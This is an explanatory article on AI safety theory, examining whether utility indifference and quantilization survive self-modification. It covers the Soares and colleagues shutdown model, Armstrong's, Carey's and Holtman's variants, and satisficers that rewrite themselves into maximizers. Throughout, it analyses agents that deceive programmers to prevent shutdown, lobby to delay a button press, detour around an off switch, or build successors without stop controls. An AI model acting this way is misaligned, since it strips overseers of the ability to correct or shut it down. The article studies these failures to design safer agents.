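# Whether utility indifference and quantilization survive self-modification

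## What it means for a safe design to survive self-modification

Utility indifference and quantilization are two proposals from AI safety research for limiting what a very capable artificial agent will do. Both change how the agent ranks and chooses its actions. Utility indifference aims for an agent that has no reason to stop people from pressing its off switch or to get them to press it. Quantilization aims for an agent that does a task well without searching for the most extreme way to do it. Research on whether these designs survive self-modification is mostly theoretical and uses small mathematical models of idealized agents.

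A safeguard of this kind is part of the agent's software, and a capable agent may be able to write software. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that, at the start of a construction project, is writing new software to run all the heavy machinery. The agent may stop safely when someone presses its off switch, but whether the machines also stop depends on the code it wrote. The same problem arises when the agent starts extra processes, rewrites its own source code or designs its replacement. Here, *successor* means any agent that an agent builds or turns itself into, including sub-agents and rewritten versions of itself.

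Soares and colleagues call an agent *corrigible* if it tolerates or assists outside correction, and their definition requires that any new agents it creates also be corrigible. This condition is natural because successors may end up doing most of the agent's work.

### Building a successor is an action like any other

An agent in this literature has beliefs, which assign a probability to each outcome of each action, and a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities. An *expected utility maximizer* (from here on, a maximizer) always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

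An agent following this procedure evaluates building a successor the same way it evaluates laying a brick. It predicts what will happen if the successor exists and scores the prediction with its utility function. In a 2008 talk, published as a transcript by Omohundro (2009) in *AGI-08 Talk*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro counted changes to an agent's own software or hardware as ordinary actions. Their stakes are unusual because their effects, such as the benefit of a faster algorithm or the damage from a botched edit to the agent's goals, last for the rest of the agent's existence.

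*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) gives a formal model of self-modification. Each action consists of something the agent does in the world and a choice of the policy (the full rule for choosing actions) it will follow at the next step. The agent leaves itself unmodified by choosing its current policy again. In a variant of the model, the agent chooses its next utility function instead of its next policy.

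Designers may not be able to prevent self-modification by forbidding it. Omohundro argued informally that a capable agent would treat a ban as one more obstacle. An agent that cannot change its own code might build a proxy to run the forbidden computation, or add an interpreted layer on top of its code and change that. Soares and colleagues raise a related objection to penalizing an agent for building agents without off switches. The penalty leaves the original incentive in place and gives the agent a reason to search for whatever the penalty's wording fails to cover. These problems motivate designs in which the agent itself scores safe successors above unsafe ones.

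### Consistency and stability

A design is *reflectively consistent* if it would approve a successor of the same design, though it may approve others too. It is *reflectively stable* if it approves only successors of the same design. Yudkowsky adds in *Reflective stability* that stability is always relative to some property of the agent. An agent that values only paperclips will build only successors that value paperclips, so its goal is stable, but it may replace every algorithm it runs on.

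The difference between the two properties matters because agents may rebuild themselves many times. Suppose an agent with a consistent design has a 90 percent chance of choosing the same design at each rebuild. The chance that it keeps that design through twenty rebuilds is 0.9 to the twentieth power, or about 12 percent. If it switches to a different design that is stable, it will never switch back. So a designer who wants a safeguard to last needs stability, or at least some other reason why the agent will never pick the unsafe options.

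Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) study the same issue in *Understanding Trust*, where they call it *tiling*. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them over time. They point out that a single property seldom tiles alone, because an argument that it persists usually depends on other features of the agent, which must also persist.

Stability is also not a virtue in itself. The paperclip agent is stable, and that is bad news for everyone else.

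### Why a maximizer keeps its utility function

The standard example of a stable design is the plain maximizer. One that cares about the total number of paperclips made over its lifetime would reject a rewrite that made it care about cakes instead. After the rewrite, it would make cakes and stop making paperclips, and the agent judges that future by its current utility function, which counts only paperclips.

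Parts of this argument, which began informally, are now theorems. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proves that an agent which modifies itself only for a strict gain will not choose to change its utility function. Everitt and colleagues dropped the strict-gain condition and showed that every optimal policy in their model, however it breaks ties, makes only harmless modifications. Their proof assumes that the agent has acted optimally so far, as judged by its first utility function, and is considering a next policy that would act worse after some observation. Because the agent gives every observation some positive probability, installing that policy has a strictly lower expected score than keeping the original, so an optimal agent does not install it. The same reasoning applies at each later step.

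The result holds only if the agent foresees how a modification will change its later actions and judges those actions by its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a chess-playing agent that finds a bug through which it can set its own utility to the maximum, whatever happens on the board. If the agent scores the future by whatever utility function it will have by then, it exploits the bug to get a perfect score. If it predicts its future as though edits to itself had no effect, it is indifferent between editing and not editing, and may wreck itself by accident. An agent that meets both conditions leaves its goal alone because it can see that its altered self would play worse chess.

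There are exceptions even for a maximizer that meets them. Omohundro lists three:

- a utility function that refers to its own stored contents;
- one so large that deleting unused parts saves worthwhile resources;
- a conflict in which visibly adopting a taste for revenge deters an opponent.

Demski and colleagues likewise need what they call a fairness assumption for their theorems about maximizers, which they offer as sketches. They assume that an agent's results depend on how it behaves, not on whether it came to behave that way by modifying itself. Without such an assumption, the environment could penalize an agent for staying the same.

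Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that drops a goal will do worse by that goal later, but by then it no longer has the goal, so it never fails to pursue a goal it holds. A critic in the LessWrong discussion of the same title answered with the example of Marian, a painter who needs two days to paint a wall blue and will lose the desire to do so unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic argued that Marian is irrational at the moment she decides not to press it, because she still wants the wall blue and is giving up a necessary means to it.

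The dispute matters less here than it might seem, because Southan and co-authors ask what rationality demands of any agent with a goal, while a maximizer in the sense used here scores the whole future by its current utility function. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues settles the matter for that agent within their model. One of Southan's group also allowed in the same discussion that an AI might keep its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality alone.

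However, this protects a mistaken utility function exactly as well as a correct one. Soares and colleagues consider an agent that maximizes a utility function U and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U\*. Switching to U\* scores badly according to U, so the agent has an incentive to prevent the switch, by deceiving the programmers if necessary. Shutdown usually scores badly too, because the agent can achieve little once it is off. Omohundro gives the example of a chess-playing robot that resists being unplugged because it could then play no more games.

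### The satisficer, an early failure

If maximizing is the problem, the obvious remedy is a *satisficer*, an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility passes a fixed threshold. Yudkowsky discusses the idea in *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, using the example of painting a car pink. Utility is 1 if at least one car ends up pink and 0 otherwise, so a plan's expected utility is its chance of success.

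A maximizer is unsafe even with this modest goal. It ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance, and it will use any amount of energy and matter to gain that difference. A satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 is free to carry out an ordinary plan with a brush and a can of paint.

But a satisficer that can build successors has other plans to consider. Suppose it expects a copy of itself to succeed with probability 0.95 and a maximizer with probability 0.99.

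| Action | Expected utility | Satisficer with threshold 0.95 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paint carelessly | 0.90 | rejects | rejects |
| Build a satisficer | 0.95 | accepts | rejects |
| Build a maximizer | 0.99 | accepts | chooses |

Both successors meet the threshold. It rules out plans that are too weak but not plans that are too strong, so the rule doesn't keep the satisficer from becoming a maximizer and permanently losing its mildness. In Yudkowsky's terms, the satisficer is reflectively consistent, since it would accept another satisficer as its successor, but it is not reflectively stable.

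The point is older than that entry. Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, made a stronger claim, as the title suggests: becoming a maximizer is often the easy way for a satisficer to reach its threshold. Armstrong started from an inequality,

E(U, given an agent that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, given an agent that satisfices U),

where E stands for expected value. It holds because a maximizer always makes the decision with the highest expected utility and a satisficer sometimes does not, leaving aside cases where others penalize an agent for being a maximizer. Now suppose the satisficer has some complicated strategy that would meet its target. It can work through the strategy itself, or it can turn into a maximizer and leave the strategy to that. For an agent that already knows how to improve itself, the second route may well be simpler.

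One reader of the post asked why a satisficer would change if it already expects to pass its threshold. Armstrong replied that staying the same might not meet the threshold, whereas changing would. Another reader gave the example of Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, who goes on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down, 10. As a satisficer she will take the 9, because it meets her target, so her expected result before the toss is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below the target. As a maximizer she would hold out for the 10, and her expected result would be ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, so she can meet her target only by rewriting herself. A satisficer that picked its whole strategy in advance would not need the rewrite, but only because it would already turn down the 9, as a maximizer does.

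Sally's case is contrived, and it shows only that a satisficer sometimes has a positive reason to change. In general, the evidence supports the weaker claim that the rule permits the change. Whether a given satisficer makes it depends on how it chooses among actions that all satisfy the rule, which, as another commenter noticed, the definition doesn't specify. Armstrong thought a rule against building maximizers would have to be extremely well made. Yudkowsky's entry gives a reason: even a thermostat pushes part of the world toward a target, and it is hard to say where harmless tools end and dangerous optimizers begin.

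### What the two safeguards try to do

Under utility indifference, the agent still maximizes utility, but its designers change the utility function. They add a compensating term that applies if someone presses the off switch, chosen so that the agent expects the same utility whether or not anyone presses it. The agent should then have no motive to fight its operators over the switch.

A quantilizer starts from a trusted range of actions, such as those a person might plausibly take, and picks at random from the better part of that range instead of maximizing. This gives it a definite way to choose among good options, which the satisficer lacked. In Yudkowsky's entry, the key idea is that a quantilizer is not equally willing to stay as it is or rewrite itself into a maximizer, but the entry presents this as a promising sign, without proof.

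Self-modification threatens utility indifference and quantilization differently. An indifferent agent could remain a maximizer through every rewrite and still build machines that ignore the off switch. The worry about a quantilizer is closer to the one about a satisficer, that one of its good options may be to build a maximizer.

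## The 2015 proof that an indifferent agent will not pay to keep its off switch

The claim that an indifferent agent could build machines that ignore its off switch comes from a proof by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong. The first three worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. Armstrong, who first proposed utility indifference, worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. MIRI announced the work in *New paper* in October 2014, three months before Soares presented it at a workshop.

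"Corrigibility" (2015) defines an indifferent agent in a very small model of the shutdown problem and checks which requirements for safe shutdown the agent meets. The agent meets some of them, but the equation that shows this also shows that it will not give up anything, however small, to make its successors shut down when the switch is pressed.

Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to fit real systems with buttons in this way. Shutdown is the crudest form of correction, which makes it a convenient test case for other forms.

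### A model with two actions and a button

In the model, the agent first takes an action, a1, which covers building machines, writing software and rewriting its own code. The programmers then press the shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent learns which they did from an observation, o. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2, which covers shutting down or carrying on.

The agent maximizes a utility function U that scores the whole sequence of a1, o and a2. It can foresee that some first actions make a press more likely and others less likely. It plans backwards by working out which second action it would choose after each observation, then picking its first action accordingly.

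The programmers must combine two utility functions into U. The *normal utility*, U_N, is their first attempt at specifying what they want done. It may be flawed, which is why they want a shutdown button. The *shutdown utility*, U_S, rewards a safe and complete shutdown.

Soares and colleagues take U_S as given and admit that this is unrealistic. On a building site, an agent that halts every machine at once may endanger people nearby, and an agent ordered to dismantle whatever it has started would have to keep parts of itself running for hours or days. But if the design fails even when U_S describes a proper shutdown perfectly, a better description will not fix it.

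### The five requirements

Soares and colleagues list five things that U should do:

1. It must give the agent an incentive to shut down after a press.
2. It must not give the agent an incentive to prevent a press.
3. It must not give the agent an incentive to press the button itself or otherwise cause a press.
4. It must give the agent an incentive to build successors only insofar as those successors also obey shutdown commands.
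5. Otherwise, the agent should maximize U_N.

The agent must not cause its own shutdown button to be pressed, because an agent that wants to be off but cannot reach the button might do damage on purpose to frighten the programmers into pressing it. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, drops this requirement because encouraging shutdown may be desirable when an agent's actions would otherwise lead to catastrophe.

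The last two items matter most here. The fourth is the *successor requirement*, and the fifth is the *normal-work requirement*. Without the fifth, an agent that never did anything would satisfy the list.

Later writers still treat the successor requirement separately. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) constructs goals that meet the other four requirements directly but needs an extension to cover new agents. Thorstad's discussion does not cover how to preserve shutdown in an evolving system.

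### Why a fixed reward for shutdown fails

The simplest way to build U is to score the agent by U_N if nobody presses the button, and to give it a fixed reward, c, for shutting down if somebody does. The size of c wouldn't matter to an agent that cared only about U_S, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change the agent's preferences. But it matters a great deal to an agent that also cares about U_N, because that agent can compare c with the utility it would get by carrying on.

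Suppose the agent's ordinary plan is worth 100 by U_N and leaves a 0.5 chance of a press. It could instead spend 1 unit of U_N on deceiving the programmers, which cuts the chance of a press to 0.1. The two plans have these expected utilities:

- ordinary plan: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × c
- deception: 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × c

The agent prefers the manipulative plan whenever c is below 97.75. Theorem 1 shows that such a threshold exists for any action that lowers the chance of a press but also lowers U_N. The formula in its proof starts with the value of the manipulative plan (99) and subtracts the U_N lost by manipulating (1), multiplied by the ordinary plan's chance of no press (0.5) and divided by the drop in the chance of a press (0.4). This gives 99 − (1 × 0.5 / 0.4) = 97.75.

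Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. If the agent can spend 1 unit on a trick that raises the chance of a press to 0.9, the trick has an expected value of 0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × c, which is higher than the ordinary plan's whenever c is above 100.25.

A reward c between 97.75 and 100.25 would remove both temptations in this example. But the safe range shrinks as the agent loses less utility by manipulating. If it loses 0.1 per trick instead of 1, c has to lie between 99.775 and 100.025, and as the loss approaches zero the range narrows to 100, the utility the agent expects from carrying on. A very capable agent may well lose little by manipulating.

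Soares and colleagues therefore consider setting the reward, c, equal to the most U_N the agent could get if the button is not pressed. This works in the simplest version of the model, but in practice the designers may not know that figure when they build the agent, and it will change. An agent that wins the lottery after its designers have fixed c has much more to lose from shutdown and begins to resist it, while an agent whose prospects collapse has a reason to get the button pressed.

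A flat reward for switching off is also the same whether or not machines the agent built beforehand keep running. To count a shutdown that leaves them running as bad, U_S has to depend on the first action as well as the second.

### The correction term

The indifferent agent of Soares and colleagues replaces the fixed reward with an adjustment that depends on the first action:

- if nobody presses the button, U = U_N
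- if somebody presses it, U = U_S + f(a1)

The *correction term*, f, is

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1].

E stands for expected value and the vertical bar for "given that". The first term is the normal utility the agent expects if it takes action a1 and nobody presses the button. The agent receives this amount as a bonus after a press, which makes up for what it expected to achieve without one and so removes its reason to prevent a press. The second term is the shutdown utility the agent expects if it takes a1 and somebody presses the button. Subtracting this amount removes any reason to cause a press for the shutdown reward.

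The correction term f can be computed even though its definition looks circular. Computing f requires knowing what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, and U contains f. But by the time of the second action, the first action is in the past, so f is a fixed number that adds the same amount to every option the agent still has and cannot change which one ranks highest. The agent's behavior after a press therefore depends on U_S alone, so one can work out that behavior first and then compute f.

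This observation also implies that after a press the agent acts exactly as a maximizer of U_S would (Theorem 3). The design therefore meets the first requirement on the list.

### The proof that the button drops out

The central result, Theorem 4, follows from a short calculation. Fix some first action a1 and ask what the agent expects from it.

1. If nobody presses the button, U is just U_N. The expectation in this case is E[U_N | no press; a1].
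2. If somebody presses it, U is U_S + f(a1). Since f(a1) is a fixed number once a1 is fixed, the expectation is E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1).
3. Now write out f(a1) in full. The expression becomes E[U_S | press; a1] + E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]. The first and last terms cancel and leave E[U_N | no press; a1].
4. Both cases have the same expected value, so the overall average is that value too, whatever the probability of a press:

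E[U; a1] = E[U_N | no press; a1].

The agent ranks its first actions only by the normal utility they would bring if nobody pressed the button. The right-hand side has no separate term for the probability of a press or for the shutdown utility.

In the earlier example, the ordinary plan is now worth 100 and deception is worth 99, no matter how much it changes the chance of a press. More generally, the agent will not accept even the smallest loss in U_N merely to make a press more or less likely, which is what the designers wanted from indifference.

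Theorem 5 restates the result in terms of behavior. The agent chooses its first action exactly as a maximizer of U_N would if it believed nobody would press the button. If nobody does press it, the agent continues to maximize U_N in the second step. The design therefore also meets the normal-work requirement in a very strict sense.

Soares and colleagues show in the same paper that the indifferent agent does not fully meet the requirements against preventing or causing a press of its off switch. Because it acts as though no press will come, it can have an incentive to arrange for one if a coin toss goes badly.

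The calculation also requires each case in f to have a nonzero probability, a condition the theorem does not state. Holtman (2019), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, points out that an agent with good foresight may be certain that a press is coming. The formula then includes the expected U_N given an event of probability zero, which is undefined. This happened routinely in Holtman's simulated world, where the agent predicts the future perfectly. Setting the undefined value to zero produced an agent that lobbied to delay the press. The proof holds as stated for an agent that remains unsure whether the programmers will press the button.

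### What the agent does with its machinery

The design fails the successor requirement. Here v_N(a1) is the normal utility the agent expects from action a1 if nobody presses the button, and v_S(a1) is the shutdown utility it expects if somebody does. Suppose the agent can carry out a project in two ways, one reckless and one careful. The reckless way is better by ε under U_N, and the careful way is better by δ under U_S.

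By Theorem 4, the agent values each option at its v_N, so the reckless option beats the careful one by exactly ε, and δ has no effect on the choice. Theorem 6 states the general rule that the agent prefers the reckless option no matter how small ε is or how large δ is.

The trade can be lopsided. In the construction project, suppose there is a 0.5 chance that the off switch will be pressed. The agent can write software with a stop control that brings the heavy machinery to a safe halt when the agent shuts down, or it can leave the control out and save a little programming time.

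| | Without a stop control | With a stop control |
|---|---|---|
| Normal utility if nobody presses | 100 | 99.9 |
| Shutdown utility if somebody presses | −1000 | 0 |
| Correction term | 100 − (−1000) = 1100 | 99.9 − 0 = 99.9 |
| Corrected utility after a press | −1000 + 1100 = 100 | 0 + 99.9 = 99.9 |
| Expected utility | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100 | 0.5 × 99.9 + 0.5 × 99.9 = 99.9 |

The agent compares 100 with 99.9 and omits the control, even though the shutdown utility U_S is working as intended. The agent knows that U_S counts the runaway machines as a loss of 1000 units.

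An agent without the correction term would do better here, because it would write the control. It would value the machinery at 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000) = −450 without the control and at 0.5 × 99.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 49.95 with it. It would leave the control out only if it thought a press was less likely than about 1 in 10,000. But this agent could improve on 49.95 by stopping anyone from pressing the button, and it would give up as much as 50 units of U_N to do so. The correction term removes that incentive, but it also removes the agent's reason to care about what happens after a press.

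Holtman reproduced this pattern in software, using a redesigned correction term and a longer sequence of steps. The agent runs a car factory. Petrol cars earn it more than electric ones until people press a button, after which petrol cars count against it and it should switch to electric. In one run, a physical process is due to destroy the agent's ability to build electric cars at the tenth step, and the agent can prevent this at the third step by forgoing one car. The indifferent agent did not do this. After the button press, it built electric cars for three steps and then stood idle. An agent with no correction term did forgo the car to protect that ability, but it also spent most of its time before the button press lobbying to delay it.

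### How the correction term pays for the damage

In the table, leaving out the stop control lowers the shutdown utility by 1000, from 0 to −1000, but raises the correction term by 1000.1, from 99.9 to 1100. The subtracted part contributes 1000 of that rise, which cancels the damage, and the bonus contributes the other 0.1, which reflects the time saved. So the agent expects to come out 0.1 ahead even if somebody presses the button and the machines keep running.

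After the off switch is pressed, Theorem 3 applies and the agent acts to maximize U_S, so it would do whatever it could to halt the machines. But it wrote their software before the press, when it had no reason to prepare for one.

Arbital's *Utility indifference*, which credits the argument to Yudkowsky and Fallenstein, traces the problem to subtracting a utility function from the agent's score, because anything that lowers that function's value makes the correction larger. The entry recommends being suspicious of any such subtraction from the start.

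If the designers computed the correction once and froze f at 99.9, the machinery without a control would be worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1000 + 99.9), or about −400, and the agent would choose the control. But a frozen correction is only a fixed shutdown reward, and the first lottery win would make it wrong. So the designers would have to update f as the agent's prospects change.

For an agent that can modify itself, this leads to a dilemma that Arbital describes for a correction of the same general form. If the updates happen outside the utility function, as edits to the agent, the agent judges its future by its current correction. It therefore disapproves of future versions that use a different one and has a motive to block the edits. If the utility function already takes the updates into account, the agent approves of its future versions, but it also expects compensation for anything that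 spoils its shutdown. According to the entry, a self-modifying AI will not retain its shutdown function in this second case.

This is consistent with the theorem of Everitt and colleagues that an optimal agent makes only harmless changes to itself, because "harmless" there means harmless by the agent's current utility function. The indifferent agent's current utility function is U, and by Theorem 4 a future with a broken shutdown has the same expected U as one with a working shutdown, provided the two are equally good for normal work. Losing the shutdown behavior is therefore harmless by that standard.

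### Two requirements in conflict

Soares and colleagues argue that the failure follows from the behavior the formula is meant to produce. Before a press, the design makes the agent behave exactly like a maximizer of U_N. A true maximizer of U_N would take the extra 0.1 and leave out the stop control, because it gives no weight to U_S. An agent that imitates one exactly must do the same. Read strictly, the normal-work requirement therefore directly conflicts with the successor requirement.

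Any design that chooses the same first action as a maximizer of U_N will omit the control in this example, whether or not it uses this particular correction term. To get the control built, the designers have to accept an agent that sometimes does slightly worse at its normal work.

This does not show that the five requirements are logically inconsistent. The last one begins with "otherwise", and a looser reading would let the agent sacrifice some U_N wherever the other four call for it. But the two utility functions do not determine how much normal work a working off switch is worth, because the scale of a utility function is arbitrary. Multiplying every value of U_S by a million leaves the preferences it describes unchanged. Whether the agent should give up 0.1 units of U_N to avoid losing 1000 units of U_S therefore depends on an exchange rate that somebody has to set.

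In a footnote, Soares and colleagues reject the idea of avoiding the question by telling the agent to preserve its shutdown behavior no matter what. Such an agent might use valuable resources to verify repeatedly that it could still shut down.

They were more optimistic about the coin-toss problem, which they thought some form of counterfactual reasoning might fix. They thought the neglect of successors would be harder to fix, because compensating the agent for utility lost in a shutdown is close to the whole idea of utility indifference. They mention that Armstrong's own variant avoids this failure, though it still makes agents act as if they held false beliefs. They conjectured, without proof, that perhaps no simple combination of U_N and U_S of this form would meet all five requirements, and that a solution might have to abandon utility maximization.

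### How far the result reaches

The agent in Theorem 6 will not do extra work to have a stop control, but it does not want to get rid of one either. If the machines in the example arrived with a control already installed, and removing it took 0.1 units of work, the agent would compare 100 for leaving it in place with 99.9 for taking it out. It would therefore leave the control alone, and would not look for ways to disable it. Carey and Everitt (2023) state the result carefully in *Human Control*, saying that indifferent agents "need not be incentivised" to avoid creating successors that resist correction, or to preserve equipment that only matters during a shutdown.

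How reassuring this is depends on how often safety features use no resources. Even a small amount of time or computing power counts, and most safety features use some of both. An agent that rewrites its code to run faster will find that the shutdown routine takes up memory and contributes nothing to U_N, so it has a reason to delete the routine. The button is also at risk. If the easiest copper to get on the site is in the button's spare cable, the agent will take it and make the programmers' signal less reliable, even though no one intended that.

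Theorem 6 does not apply to exact ties. If machinery with a stop control and machinery without one are equally good by U_N, then ε is zero, the agent gives both options the same expected utility, and nothing in the design determines which it picks. Holtman also simulated this case. The factory agent could build a second assembly line run by either of two kinds of sub-agent, at the same price. One kind would stop on a signal from the main agent, and the other would keep producing petrol cars no matter what. The indifferent agent had no preference between them.

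The model also contains no successors, so it is unclear how much it shows about them. It has two actions, one observation and some numbers. A machine that ignores the button is represented only by a low value of U_S for some first action, and Soares and colleagues simply assume that low value. MIRI's *Corrigibility in AI systems*, a research proposal led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, raised this limitation. Its example is an automated scientist spread over many computers, which shuts down on command but leaves uncontrolled sub-agents running the laboratories. According to the proposal, Soares and colleagues could only speculate about such cases, and a proper analysis needs a model in which the agent is part of its environment.

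The criticism is fair, but it only somewhat weakens the theorem. A richer model is needed to determine which successors an agent can build and what they would do. But once the agent has formed expectations about this, it still has to compare its options, and if it uses this correction term to compare them, the shutdown utility cancels as before.

Holtman's more fundamental objection is that the 2015 model treats the utility function as what Holtman calls a "Platonic" entity, one that exists outside the world and that no event can alter. An agent in such a model has no reason to protect its utility function, and Holtman attributes part of the negative conclusion to this. When Holtman placed the reward function inside the simulated world, where the agent could change it, the agent with the redesigned correction term avoided changes that would have altered its behavior after a button press.

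The evidence is therefore weaker for changes to the agent's goals than for changes to its machinery. Soares and colleagues infer that an agent would let its own shutdown goal decay, but goals cannot decay in their model, and a different correction term can give a different answer. The result about machinery does not depend on where the utility function is located. In Holtman's simulations, the same agent guarded its reward function but would not give up a single car to keep its electric assembly line working.

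## Attempts to make indifferent agents keep the off switch, 2015 to 2020

Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of Soares and colleagues, presented his own version of utility indifference at the same 2015 workshop. His paper does not support their belief that this version already avoided the successor failure.

### Armstrong's version and its bad bets

Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, describes an agent that pursues one utility function, u, until it receives a signal to switch to another, v. For an off switch, u is the normal utility and v is the shutdown utility. The signal travels along a wire to a random device, which almost always lets it through but very occasionally blocks it permanently. Armstrong wanted the device because a single physical event on a wire is much easier to define for a machine than "nobody ever presses the button."

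When the signal gets through, the agent's utility function changes from u to

v − E(v | signal gets through) + E(u | signal blocked),

plus any constants left over from earlier switches. Like the 2015 correction term, this subtracts what the agent expects under its new goal and adds a bonus for the old one. The two versions differ in the bonus. Soares and colleagues use what the agent expects if nobody presses the button. Armstrong uses what it expects if the device happens to block the signal.

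Armstrong proves that this agent acts as a pure maximizer of u before the switch and a pure maximizer of v afterwards, and that it gains nothing by hastening or preventing the switch. The bad gambles come from the bonus. In one of Armstrong's lemmas, the agent can raise u now or raise it by a different amount later, when it knows it will have switched to v. Suppose the amounts are 10 now and 11 later. If the agent acts now, its bonus is 10. If it waits, its bonus is 11, because an agent whose signal had been blocked would still maximize u and collect the 11. So the agent waits, switches to v and never collects anything.

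The same agent would accept a bet that wins 1 unit if the device blocks the signal and loses 1000 if it doesn't, however unlikely a block is. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief", meaning that the agent behaves as if a particular event could never happen. The agent holds no false belief and could state the odds correctly. Armstrong altered its values precisely to avoid feeding wrong facts to a potential superintelligence.

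The formula still has the successor failure. With the earlier figures for the heavy machinery and its stop control, it gives, after the switch,

- without the control: −1000 − (−1000) + 100 = 100
- with the control: 0 − 0 + 99.9 = 99.9

and the agent leaves the control out, as before. Armstrong concedes as much in a footnote, which lists the creation of subagents without the value-updating part among the known problems with indifference. The paper suggests that a small tweak might fix these problems but doesn't supply one. It also notes that the agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a tiny gain now, and calls this a feature of the setup, because indifference requires it. So Soares and colleagues were too generous to their co-author on this point.

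### The coin toss

Armstrong's random device fixes a different problem. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that gets 10 units of normal utility if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the toss, its expected utility is 5. It can instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. After a press, the 2015 correction term gives the agent the utility it expects given that the button is not pressed. With the arm in place, the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so that expectation is 10, and the agent builds the arm.

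In a richer setting, such an agent could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they went badly. It would also have a reason to tamper with people who tend to shut it down after good news.

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help. Their formula uses conditional reasoning, which treats the absence of a press as evidence, and with the arm in place that evidence implies heads. A counterfactual version would instead consider what would happen if something stopped the press and left everything else, including the coin, unchanged. The arm would then be worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, the same as watching. Armstrong's device has the same effect physically, since a blocked signal gives the agent no information about the coin.

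The change doesn't help with successors. In the machinery example, whether somebody presses the button gives no information about anything else, so the conditional and counterfactual expectations are equal and the damage cancels exactly as before. The coin problem arises from how the agent estimates its compensation, but the stop control goes missing because the agent receives any compensation at all.

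### Carey's detour around the button

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studied indifference in a different kind of agent. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine is unsure what a person wants and learns from the person's instructions. It has a reason to obey a shutdown order because the order is evidence that carrying on would be bad. Carey asked what happens if the machine's code contains an error.

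The person's preferences depend on a hidden number, θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The machine has two options:

- a safe action worth 1
- a risky action worth 2 − 52θ, which is 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1

With probability 0.1, a sign error makes the machine read the risky payoff as 2 + 52θ. It then takes the risky action whatever the person says, because 2 and 54 are both more than 1. The error coincides with θ = 1 in 5 percent of games, and the person loses 50 units in each, an average loss of 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 units per game. No outcome gives the person more than 2 units, so the person loses overall.

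Carey then added an off switch that the person can use after the machine has started on the risky path, and varied how the machine treats the switch.

| Version of the game | What a faulty machine does when told to stop | Best the person can expect |
|---|---|---|
| Machine decides whether to obey | carries on | a loss |
| Designers hard-code obedience | stops | 0.9 |
| Same, but the machine can go around the switch | goes around it | a loss |
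| Same, with a large reward for shutting down | stops, but so does a working machine | 0 |
| Indifference, and the detour costs a little | stops | a gain |
| Indifference, and the detour earns a little | goes around it | a loss |

The two versions with indifference use what Carey calls a very naive interpretation of it. Once the machine reaches a state where the person can switch it off, it gets as much utility for shutting down as it would expect from carrying on. But this does not affect whether it goes to that state. If the faulty machine expects a utility of 54 whether or not it is shut down, and a detour would bring it 54.1 because it could reuse the switch's parts, it takes the detour. With the 2015 correction term, the machine makes the same choice, since it ranks first actions by normal utility alone.

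Carey points out that the detour could equally represent the machine removing the parts that would carry out a shutdown. On that reading, this form of indifference also does not make machines preserve their shutdown behavior in subagents.

Carey suggests instead setting the shutdown reward equal to the reward the machine would expect if it avoided shutdown, including by a detour. The machine then values shutting down and escaping equally, and the theory often doesn't determine which it picks. Designers could break ties by having the machine defer to the person, but ties would occur whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown. The machine would therefore defer nearly all the time, which defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy, and Carey left this problem unresolved.

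A single invented game can't show how often real machines would take the detour. However, the result switches between a gain and a loss depending on whether the detour's payoff is slightly negative or slightly positive, and Carey thought the two equally realistic. Carey wanted a short, verified piece of code that could override the machine, together with "some small incentive" for the machine to keep that code, which exact indifference doesn't provide.

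### Holtman's correction term

Holtman claimed in 2019 to have met all five of the 2015 requirements, using the simulated car factory described earlier.

The state of this world consists of the reward function stored in the agent's hardware and everything else. The reward function scores each step, and the agent tries to maximize the total, with later steps counting slightly less. Like the maximizer in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, the agent judges the future by its current reward function and foresees how a change to that function would alter its behavior.

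The stored function pays a normal reward, R_N, before a press and a shutdown reward, R_S, after it. At the moment of the press it adds a one-off correction,

f = V(R_N) − V(R_S).

V(R_N) is the total the agent could earn from the present state by continuing to pursue R_N, and V(R_S) is the total it could earn by pursuing R_S instead.

The 2015 formula calculates expected utility from the agent's last action, conditional on the button being pressed or not pressed. Holtman's formula calculates it from the agent's actual state, without conditioning on either event. It therefore stays well defined when a press is certain, and the agent can't raise its expected utility by using an arm to press the button after bad luck.

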